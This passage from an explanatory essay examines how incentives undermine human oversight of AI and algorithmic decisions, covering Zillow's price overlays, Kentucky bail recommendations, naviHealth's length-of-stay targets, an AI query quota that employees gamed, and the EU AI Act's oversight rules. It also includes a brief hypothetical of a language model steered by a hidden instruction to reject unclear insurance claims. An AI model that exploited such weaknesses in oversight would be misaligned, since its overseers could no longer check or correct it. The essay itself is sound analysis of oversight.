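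Whether Zillow's decision to pay more than its own estimates was gaming depends on whom it served. Buying market share might have helped the whole company. If so, it differs from a salesperson lowering a forecast to earn a bonus. But executives work for shareholders, and they can pursue their own growth goals at the shareholders' expense. Shareholders could judge that risk only if they knew Zillow was paying above its estimates.

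### What Zillow told investors, and what the courts decided

In August 2021, Zillow attributed its record purchases partly to "the progress we have made in strengthening our pricing models". It did not explicitly mention Project Ketchup or the overlays. Its lawyers later argued that investors could have inferred them, because the company had said it was "testing price elasticity in this hot housing market" and expected its returns to fall back within the intended range later that year. Testing price elasticity here means finding out how many more owners will sell at a higher price, so an attentive investor might well have guessed that Zillow was raising its offers, but it would have been harder to guess that a standing rule was raising them above the company's own estimates.

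Zillow also argued that applying the overlays was no different from adjusting its models. This is reasonable for an overlay based on evidence about house prices, which would be a crude improvement to the model. It is much less convincing for an overlay chosen to reach a target number of purchases, because that overlay would grow whenever Zillow missed the target, even if the price estimates were perfect.

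The courts never decided which kind of overlay this was. Their rulings concerned whether the case could continue:

- **December 2022:** In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2022), Judge Thomas Zilly refused to dismiss the lawsuit, apart from claims about one set of forward-looking remarks. At that stage the judge had to treat the investors' allegations as true.
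- **August 2024:** The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024) allowed the investors to sue as a group. Zillow had argued that the bad news in late 2021 didn't match the information it had supposedly concealed, so the fall in its share price couldn't show that its earlier statements had kept the price up.
- **September 2025:** A federal appeals court upheld that decision. It found that the later news suggested Zillow's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired".
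- **October 5, 2026:** The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, as reported in KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. Zillow's lawyers maintained that the company had disclosed the risks of a business decision that simply hadn't worked out.

A trial might have resolved the dispute about motive. According to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, the judge had scheduled one for September 2027. On October 28, 2026, Zillow instead agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and it expected insurance to cover about $48 million of that.

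No court had approved the settlement when the parties announced it. Hagens Berman (2026), the law firm representing the investors, still had to request preliminary approval. Investors could then object or leave the group before the judge decided on final approval.

In a similar lawsuit, retirement funds alleged that Opendoor had made false statements about its AI-powered pricing algorithm. A federal judge in Arizona gave final approval to a $39 million settlement, according to Mealey's *Investors, Online Home-Selling Company Reach $39M Settlement In Stock-Drop Suit* (2026). Both lawsuits were about how a company had described its pricing to investors. A company is generally free to overrule its own model, but it takes a legal risk if it then credits the model with the results.

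### Who could object?

The data scientist said that Zillow staff openly discussed the overlays in monthly planning meetings of about 50 people. But the employees who objected could not remove them. According to Jaeger, the pricing analyst complained to a manager, who never followed up. The data scientist asked a superior whether Zillow was worried about paying too much, and learned that the superior wasn't the one making the decision.

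The analyst also had a personal reason to object. Zillow assessed its analysts partly on the accuracy of their valuations, and the add-ons threatened the analyst's record. When Zillow asked the analyst to review homes that hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days, the analyst always blamed the add-on and concluded that the original price would have worked. The analyst may have been right, but someone defending their own valuations would probably reach the same conclusion.

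Zillow had therefore given some employees a reason to care about accuracy, but managers with a purchase goal controlled the final price. Adding more analysts might not have helped, since they would have faced the same locked cell in the spreadsheet. Only someone who could suspend the overlay and wasn't responsible for buying homes could have objected effectively. At the American bank with the loan officers' bonus scheme, the risk managers filled that role.

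### Overlays on banks' loan-loss models

Banks routinely use overlays when they estimate how much they will lose on their loans. Their models are based on past defaults, so managers add an overlay when conditions change in a way the data doesn't cover. During the pandemic, for example, government support prevented many defaults that such a deep recession would normally have caused, and models built on earlier recessions could not account for it.

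A bank's managers may also have a stake in the result, because a higher loss estimate reduces this year's profit. Suppose a model predicts losses of €100 million and managers add a 20% overlay. The overlay lowers this year's profit by €20 million. If losses turn out to be €100 million, the bank can release the extra €20 million and report a higher profit later. Managers could use this to move profit from a good year to a bad one, or they could protect this year's profit by keeping the overlay too small. A cautious manager with no such motive might also choose 20%.

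Unlike Zillow, banks have outsiders who can question the number. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, accepts overlays for risks that models miss, but expects banks to justify and document them. A bank that names the risk behind an overlay also gives its supervisor a way to tell when the overlay should end. Zillow's overlay would have been easier to challenge if managers had written down how much of it reflected expected price growth and what evidence would make them reduce it.

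A company could do something similar with a large language model by giving it a standing instruction, such as to recommend rejecting an insurance claim whenever the evidence is unclear. Zillow's analysts could at least see their own price next to the add-on, but this instruction would shape the model's answer before any employee saw it. Employees would have no baseline to compare the answer with unless the company also ran the model without the instruction.

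## When do people go along with an AI output to protect themselves?

People go along with an AI output to protect themselves when a mistake would hurt them more if they had overridden the output than if they had followed it. Zillow's analysts could not change the final offer, but many reviewers who are free to correct an output also leave it alone. If they think the output is wrong and keep quiet to avoid blame, they are acting strategically, just as people who pad a forecast are.

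The pressure to protect oneself by going along with an AI output works against the one in Weitzner's model, where workers overrule an algorithm to look capable. A reviewer can earn credit for a successful override but has nobody else to blame for a failed one. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether superiors notice successes as well as failures.

### The extra cost of a mistake against advice

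McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person choosing between a safe action and a risky one. For a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial, jail is the safe action and release is the risky one.

Let *c*₁ be the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and *c*₂ the harm of releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime or miss court. A judge who weighs only these harms releases the defendant if the chance of trouble is at most *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). If a bad release is three times as harmful as a needless jailing, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

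Now suppose an algorithm recommends jail. A judge who releases the defendant anyway and is wrong suffers an extra personal penalty *d*, such as an investigation or bad press. The threshold drops to *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*). If *d* is 6 on the same scale, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3 + 6), or 10%. A judge who puts the risk at 15%, after taking the recommendation into account, would release the defendant if *d* were zero but now chooses jail, despite still thinking release is better for the public.

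McLaughlin and Spiess also offer a psychological explanation for *d*. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and a recommendation may set the point from which they measure a loss. In the record, a judge who follows a recommendation for this reason looks the same as one who follows it to protect a career.

In the model, the extra penalty for mistakes made against the algorithm's advice makes decisions worse because people stop using information that the algorithm lacks. Decisions can even become less accurate than they would be with no algorithm. Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely, and is right 70% of the time. The firm adds an algorithm that is right 60% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the reviewer's. When the two disagree, the reviewer is right 61% of the time and should overrule the algorithm. But if the penalty for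 a mistake against its advice is twice that for any other mistake, the reviewer's expected penalty is 0.39 × 2 = 0.78 for overruling it and 0.61 for following it. The reviewer therefore always follows the algorithm, and accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm give no recommendation when it is unsure, because a borderline recommendation contains little information but is as risky for the reviewer to overrule as a confident one. They also propose making the algorithm less likely to give the recommendation that people follow too readily. Both remedies require the designer to know roughly how much reviewers fear overruling the algorithm, which a firm may find hard to measure.

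### Kentucky judges and a change in the law

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tests whether a recommendation changes decisions even when it contains no new information. Kentucky judges made bail decisions by phone in a few minutes. A court officer described the case and could mention whether a points-based checklist rated the defendant a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or getting arrested again.

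In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the checklist worked. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the law, using about 131,000 cases. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the cases with a recommendation. Judges could already learn the risk level, so the recommendation should have had little effect if it mattered only as information.

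The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% in cases just below the high-risk line. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges would have learned almost nothing new from these people's risk levels.

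Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced when a release went wrong. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a person the judge jailed would have caused no trouble. After June 2011, a judge could say that a release had followed the legislature's recommendation.

The results are stronger evidence against the information explanation than for the blame explanation. Judges may have followed the recommendations because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or because they disliked having to give a reason for an override. Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website more cautiously describes the results as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would include the effort of explaining an override as well as blame.

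Evidence from elections makes the blame explanation more plausible. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that just before a vote, judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and how often defendants got into trouble before trial changed little. However, the judges may also have wanted to look tough before the election, with or without an algorithm.

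When people follow a recommendation because it shields them from blame, their decisions don't always get worse. Before the Kentucky law, judges gave lenient bail in only 32% of cases, while the checklist rated 90% of cases low or moderate risk. If fear of blame had made judges too harsh, a recommendation that protected them from blame for releasing people could have corrected that bias.

Kentucky's tool was a checklist, and a law backed its recommendation. An AI system that an employer has approved and told staff to use could offer similar protection. A chatbot an employee chose on their own would probably offer less, because the employee would also have to defend that choice.

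### When a prediction becomes a standard

An algorithm that only predicts an outcome can expose people to blame instead of protecting them, because a supervisor can compare the prediction with what happened. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) explains the surprising result of a field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg this way.

The canton's employment service used a statistical model to predict how long each newly registered job seeker would be unemployed, so that caseworkers could identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early. The experiment covered 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. Caseworkers gave their own estimate for each person, then saw the model's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases.

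Caseworkers who saw the predictions shifted their effort toward the people who seemed to need it least. They were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month when the prediction was 90 days or less, and this effect weakened as the predicted duration increased. They did not clearly change how often they imposed sanctions or assigned people to training and other programs, or how many job applications they required.

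The extra attention seems to have helped job seekers who were predicted to find work quickly. They found work sooner if their caseworker had seen the prediction, and their later earnings were no lower. But under the policy, this help was intended for people predicted to take longer.

Many of these supposedly easy cases may not have been easy. Caseworkers were reallocating their time in response to model predictions that explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people actually stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates.

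Arni and Körtner attribute the shift to how supervisors judge caseworkers. Swiss employment offices have a performance index that includes how quickly people return to work, and supervisors discuss the results with caseworkers, often without formal targets. If a client stays unemployed for a long time, a caseworker can normally say the case was difficult, but that is harder to argue if the file contains a prediction of 60 days.

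In a simplified version of their model, the supervisor blames the caseworker if a client's expected unemployment lasts longer than the prediction, *p*. The caseworker expects it to last *b* days without extra help, and can shorten it by a share *e* through extra effort. To avoid blame, the caseworker needs

*e* = 1 − *p*/*b*

when *p* is smaller than *b*. If the caseworker expects 100 days and the prediction is 80, effort has to shorten the time by 20%. If the prediction is 60, the required reduction is 40%. If it is 100 or more, the caseworker is safe without doing anything extra. Shorter predictions therefore call for more effort.

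Caseworkers feel less pressure to meet a prediction that seems out of reach. A caseworker who expects 300 days and sees a prediction of 60 would have to shorten the time by 80% to match it, so one more meeting would hardly reduce the chance of blame. This fits the finding that meetings increased most when the caseworker expected a short spell and the model predicted one.

Arni and Körtner reject the more familiar explanation of cream-skimming, which means concentrating on easy cases because they improve the performance figures or respond best to help. If caseworkers were cream-skimming, they would have favored easy cases without the model too. But in the half of cases where they saw no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly.

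This is good evidence against cream-skimming as a general habit, but it doesn't rule out a version that the predictions made possible. A caseworker might hesitate to pick out easy cases from a first impression alone, but do so once a model's prediction supported that impression. That would also produce the largest effect where the impression and the prediction both indicated a short spell. The experiment varied whether caseworkers saw the prediction, but not whether they thought their supervisor could see it. A more direct test would show predictions to caseworkers and hide them from supervisors.

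The caseworkers did not edit any predictions, so a log of corrections would contain nothing unusual. Their extra effort also made some short predictions more likely to come true. A firm that later checked the model's accuracy could credit the model for the caseworkers' work.

### Staying within 1% of the algorithm

Nobody told the Swiss caseworkers to make the predictions come true, but former employees of naviHealth, an American company that manages care after hospital stays, say their managers expected almost exactly that. naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide government-funded health benefits, mostly to older people. UnitedHealth Group bought the company in 2020.

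naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of 6 million others and estimates how many days of nursing-home care the patient will need. Case managers, who are nurses or therapists, follow the patient's progress and can press for more time. If the company is going to refuse payment, one of its doctors has to make that decision.

In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on internal documents and interviews with former staff, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. For 2022, the documents set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and for 2023 the target was less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101.

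Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even if the patients needed the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing paperwork late. In earlier interviews, former employees said managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly tried to extend care needed retraining.

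UnitedHealth said that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so, and that doctors make those decisions using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

The target would be much harder to meet if it applied to each case manager rather than to the whole company. One case manager had 27 patients. If the algorithm predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% allowance would be less than five days. One patient who caught pneumonia could use up that allowance, unless others left early.

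Suppose also that the predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 42 days, or 9%. A case manager who never kept anyone too long would still miss the target about 46% of the time. Across thousands of patients, these chance differences would largely cancel out, so 1% could be a realistic company-wide target. But Ross and Herman report that the figure also appeared in a document listing an individual case manager's goals.

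In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group emphasizes that case managers cannot deny care, only approve it or refer the case to a doctor. This doesn't answer the former employees' main complaint. If case managers feared for their jobs when stays ran over, they had a reason not to approve or request extra days. A doctor could then make the final decision without hearing the strongest case for continuing care.

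An insurer may also have honest reasons to compare stays with a prediction. Nursing homes have made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and many patients would rather recover at home. An insurer could address this by reviewing unusually long stays, without penalizing case managers whose patients were sicker. The claim that case managers were penalized this way comes from a few former employees and documents STAT obtained, and UnitedHealth disputes it.

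### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Healthcare Dive reported that their complaint cited STAT's investigation and that UnitedHealth said the lawsuit had no merit. Judge John Tunheim later narrowed the case to contract claims, which depend on whether the insurer kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

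The families have since won rulings on access to evidence. In September 2025, the court refused to let UnitedHealth limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients' own cases, Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge granted at least part of the families' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* says the company must disclose internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgment.

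UnitedHealth had also objected to handing over employees' pay and disciplinary records, which it called irrelevant and highly sensitive. Those records could show whether employees had reason to fear departing from the algorithm, though they may not settle whether the insurer broke its contracts.

The case has not reached trial. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) gave the families until December 31, 2026, to ask to sue on behalf of a larger group, and set a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. Georgetown Law lists further scheduling orders from August and September 2026, so these dates may have changed.

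### What employees did to meet an AI quota

naviHealth's target measured how closely patients' stays matched the algorithm. Some companies instead measure how much their employees use AI, and employees can meet that kind of target without doing anything useful. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company in China that built an assistant on DeepSeek's language models. In its first month, March 2025, only 14.8% of eligible employees tried it.

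The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they fell short and fined those who repeatedly did so 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% of employees had used the assistant at least once. This stage had no comparison group, but the rise was so sudden that the mandate was probably responsible.

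Many employees did just enough to comply. In 12% of the months when an employee used the assistant, they submitted exactly 200 queries, and in 95% they submitted no more than 220. Usage rose sharply toward the end of the month. Gong and colleagues found that 31% of the queries were exact repeats of the employee's earlier queries that month, personal, or off-task.

In July, after complaints that the requirement took too much time, headquarters halved the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as guidance. Nineteen of the 42 branches in the study switched immediately, eight switched later, and 15 kept the old target through December.

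| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who exceeded the target by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Gong and colleagues estimated the effect of the lower target by comparing branches that had switched with those that had not. Each employee submitted about 29 fewer queries a month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. The remaining drop of about three useful queries could have been due to chance.

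Sales per salesperson rose by about 7%. This figure is less certain than the results for queries because it comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, although it held up when the researchers left out any one branch. The salespeople may have had more time for customers or used the assistant better, but the data don't show which.

Amazon had a similar problem in May 2026. According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026), the company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week. It ranked them by their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Workers ran unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, and Amazon dropped the scheme within the month.

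### Acceptance rates as a target

The Chinese study measured employees' gaming of a usage quota. It does not show that they accepted wrong answers, because the researchers could not see what anyone did with the assistant's replies. Someone who submitted the same query ten times to reach the quota may have ignored all ten answers.

The study still gives companies a reason to be wary of using acceptance rates as a target. If a fine of 2% of monthly pay was enough to make people submit pointless queries, a similar penalty could make them accept outputs they would otherwise have corrected, especially since accepting an output takes less effort than inventing a query.

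The damage could also be worse if a company sets a minimum for how many AI outputs reviewers accept. Suppose the AI is right in 85 cases out of 100 and reviewers must accept at least 90. Even a reviewer who spots every error has to accept at least five wrong outputs. If the company instead required a minimum number of overrides, a reviewer who found too few errors would have to change correct outputs.

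Gaming would also be harder to detect. Gong and colleagues could find repeated queries in the logs, but a log wouldn't show whether a reviewer accepted an output to meet a target or because they had checked it and found it correct.

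## How reliable is human oversight when the overseer has a stake?

Human oversight is least reliable for errors the overseer would rather leave alone. An overseer with a stake may be skilled, attentive and free to act, and still approve wrong outputs that suit them or change correct ones that don't. Adding a second overseer with the same stake barely helps. Policymakers often rely on human review to make AI safe, but their rules deal far more with inattention than with incentives.

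### What oversight has to assume

A reliable overseer must notice when an output is wrong, have the authority to change it, and gain nothing by staying silent about a bad output or changing a correct one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseers must want to do the job well, be competent to do it, and work where doing it well is rewarded.

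People can fail to notice errors even when they have authority and no obvious stake. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

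Overseers who notice an error also need the authority to correct it. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Zillow's pricing analysts were in a similar position.

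Some loan officers entered lower debts for applicants until the score passed. They understood the system well enough to get the result they wanted, and they controlled its inputs. Their pay gave them a reason to use that knowledge and control for their own benefit.

### Two reviewers with the same stake

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 bad sales forecasts. Of these, 300 are too low, and correcting them would raise the reviewer's own quota, so the reviewer leaves them alone. The reviewer honestly tries to correct the other 700 but overlooks 10% of them, or 70. In total, 370 bad forecasts go uncorrected, a miss rate of 37%.

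The firm then adds a second reviewer, who has the same quota and leaves the same 300 forecasts alone. Only the careless misses are independent, so the second reviewer catches 63 of the 70 forecasts that the first missed through carelessness. Both reviewers miss 307 forecasts, or 30.7%. If all their misses were independent, both would miss only 37% of 37%, or 13.7%.

With *n* such reviewers, the miss rate is

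*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ

where *s* is the share of bad outputs that none of them wants to correct and *m* is the share of the rest that each one overlooks. Adding reviewers reduces only the second term, so the rate never falls below *s*, which is 30% here. Removing the stake does much more.

| Who reviews the forecasts | Share of bad forecasts missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with the stake | 37% |
| The same reviewer, after training halves careless misses | 33.5% |
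| Two reviewers with the stake | 30.7% |
| One reviewer without the stake | 10% |
| One reviewer with the stake and one without, if either can make a correction | 3.7% |

The two reviewers with the stake would agree on 87% of the bad forecasts, because they would leave the same 307 alone and correct the same 567. A manager could easily take that agreement as a sign of careful work.

The percentages are invented, and real reviewers are less consistent. The evidence on aversion to lying suggests that some would correct a forecast against their own interest, which would lower the miss rate. But two people also tend to miss the same errors, which would raise it.

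### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, sets the rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop or sell these systems, must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 14 does not mention overseers' pay, targets or conflicts of interest.

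When a system identifies someone remotely from features such as their face, the EU AI Act requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt. The two people don't have to have different interests, so a pair with the same performance target could qualify.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They also criticize the Act for making providers responsible for overseers' awareness of the bias, when deployers, the organizations that use the systems, control the workload and many of the motives that contribute to it. A company that sells credit-scoring software, for example, can't change the bonus a bank pays its loan officers.

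The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that a reviewer who would lose their job for overriding the system lacks authority. A bonus for approving loans is harder to challenge on these grounds, because the reviewer can still refuse them.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against automation bias could make overseers reject good outputs too often. A reviewer with a stake could use a warning not to trust the AI too much as an excuse for a self-serving override.

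The EDPS's guidance goes somewhat further than the Act. In a 2025 paper, the EDPS recognizes that operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to be right. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision-making systems* (2025), which summarizes that paper, lists operators' intentions as well as their expertise among the conditions for effective oversight.

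The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns some of this into practical measures. Operators should be able to halt a system without reprisal, have a workload limit for each shift, and share high-stakes decisions with an independent second reviewer. But it doesn't cover whether the reviewer's pay depends on the result. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions and does not interpret the AI Act. It also suggests tracking how often people override the system, which could create a new incentive if managers make the figure a target.

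The European Commission may still address incentives. It plans guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on deployers' obligations, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. A company can't escape the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. Under the Commission's separate draft guidelines, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decisions, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

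Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers fast-tracked an amendment that came into force six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets these dates:

- **2 December 2027:** systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sifting job applications.
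- **2 August 2028:** systems that are high-risk because they are part of products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.
- **2 August 2030:** high-risk systems already in use that are intended for public authorities. Other systems in use before the relevant 2027 or 2028 date are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

The high-risk rules would not normally cover a company's internal sales forecasts, so much of the behavior in the forecasting studies would be unaffected even after 2028.

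### Who should have the last word?

A firm could try to avoid biased overseers by giving the AI the final decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show the drawbacks this might have.

In the model, a firm chooses among several options, such as job candidates. The best option for the firm is worth *B*, and the AI finds it with probability *E*. An employee finds their own favorite with probability *e*, which rises with effort. That favorite is worth α*B* to the firm, where α is at most 1 and is lower the more the employee's interests differ from the firm's.

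Whoever has the last word picks the option they prefer if they have found it, and otherwise accepts what the other has found. The firm can therefore expect

*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if the human decides, and

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* if the AI decides.

The employee works less hard when the AI decides, because their effort matters only if the AI finds nothing. The table uses invented numbers, with the firm's best option worth 100. The employee values that option half as much as their own favorite, and the cost of effort follows a simple formula from the paper. The employee's chance of success is 1 − *E*/2 when they make the final decision and 1 − *E* when the AI does.

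| | Well-aligned employee, AI succeeds 60% of the time | Poorly aligned employee, AI succeeds 60% of the time | Well-aligned employee, AI succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the firm of the employee's favorite | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Employee's chance of success, if the human decides | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Employee's chance of success, if the AI decides | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Firm's expected value, if the human decides | 74 | 53 | 84.5 |
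| Firm's expected value, if the AI decides | 72.8 | 68 | 90.8 |
| Firm's expected value without AI | 80 | 50 | 80 |

When the employee is well aligned with the firm and the AI is mediocre, the employee should have the final say, because their extra effort helps the firm slightly more than their bias harms it. The AI should decide if the employee is poorly aligned or the AI is much better.

The firm in the first column would do even better with no AI, because an employee without one to fall back on works hard enough to find a good option every time. Athey and colleagues conclude that firms may sometimes want a less reliable AI than they could build, since the loss from reduced human effort can exceed the gain from a better AI.

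An employee's effort in overseeing an AI helps the firm only when the employee's aims are close enough to the firm's. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a hiring manager who prefers candidates who look like them. An unbiased AI might make this manager read every application carefully, but only to build a case for the candidate they already wanted. The paper also describes an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes so much that the employee works harder to prevent them.

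The model has not been tested on data from firms. It assumes that the AI either finds the best option or detects that it has found nothing, but a real AI can be confidently wrong. An AI that forecast sales of 1,000 units without data on a major customer's departure would overrule a planner who knew about it. The firm would lose the planner's private information as well as some of their effort.

The model also assumes that people can withhold what they know but cannot falsify it. But at the bank where nobody could overrule the score, loan officers changed the inputs to get the result they wanted. Taking the final decision away from a biased employee may therefore only move the bias to an earlier stage, where it is harder to see.

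### When the reviewer protects the organization

An organization can benefit from having a human overseer even if that person rarely corrects anything. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies still make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and software vendors blame front-line employees for errors they were supposed to catch.

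Green's evidence is mainly about people's limited ability to oversee algorithms, but the argument about blame concerns incentives. An agency that expects the reviewer to take the blame has less reason to give that person enough time or power. Green adds in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

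Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead of relying on individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review this case. The evidence would reveal the effect of a stake only if it came from reviewers working under their real targets and pay. In the example above, volunteers with no quota would have caught 90% of the bad forecasts.

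*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to state bills.

### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

Most of the systems in these studies and laws produce one prediction or recommendation at a time. AI agents, which carry out many steps with little direction, are harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't keep up with the plans, actions and intermediate results that agents produce. Users have to approve one request after another and eventually stop paying close attention.

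Overseers may also lose the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of their work, so they are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

This position paper is based on other people's research. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, users' own accounts and studies of tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. This evidence makes a loss of skill plausible, but doesn't measure how much skill an agent's overseer loses over months or years.

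One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions, often in the middle of a long plan. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that organizations need oversight now.

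Their proposed remedies include regular practice without AI, breaks, and having people record their own decision before seeing the agent's. They also recommend that nobody oversee an output whose approval would benefit them, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

Separating the roles will be difficult with agents, because the person who approves an agent's actions is often the one who asked for the work. A programmer with a deadline wants the agent's code finished, but must also decide whether it is safe to run. Even a highly skilled, well-rested programmer has a reason to approve it.

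### Inattention or self-interest?

Remedies for inattention may not address self-interest. Rest, training and a clearer screen would help a tired reviewer notice more errors, but the reviewer in the forecasting example had already noticed the 300 low forecasts. More skill may even make the problem worse, as it seems to have done among the experienced loan officers who manipulated the bank's scores.

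Attention tests can also make a biased reviewer look reliable. Both the EDPS and Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If the planted errors don't affect anyone's quota, the reviewer in the example will miss only 10% of them, and the firm won't learn that the real miss rate is 37%. To detect this, the firm would need to include errors that the reviewer has a stake in leaving uncorrected.

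Removing a reviewer's stake doesn't prevent inattention either. The radiologists had no obvious reason to want the AI's wrong answers, but those answers still misled them. A reviewer who has stopped checking because it no longer benefits them may also simply look careless, so the two problems can be hard to tell apart.

### Why keep a person in charge?

CNIL, France's data protection authority, argues in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024) that decisions in areas such as justice require more than accurate prediction, because people must also weigh ethics, social context and long-term consequences. According to *Better together*, the EU's Court of Justice has held that meaningful human intervention makes automated decisions fairer. One possible explanation Laux and Ruschemeier offer for the Act's focus on automation bias is that a society might prefer some human mistakes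 to giving machines more power.

Human authority has practical benefits too. An overseer may know something the AI doesn't, as many of the student advisers at Georgia State apparently did, and making the final decision gives people a reason to find out more.

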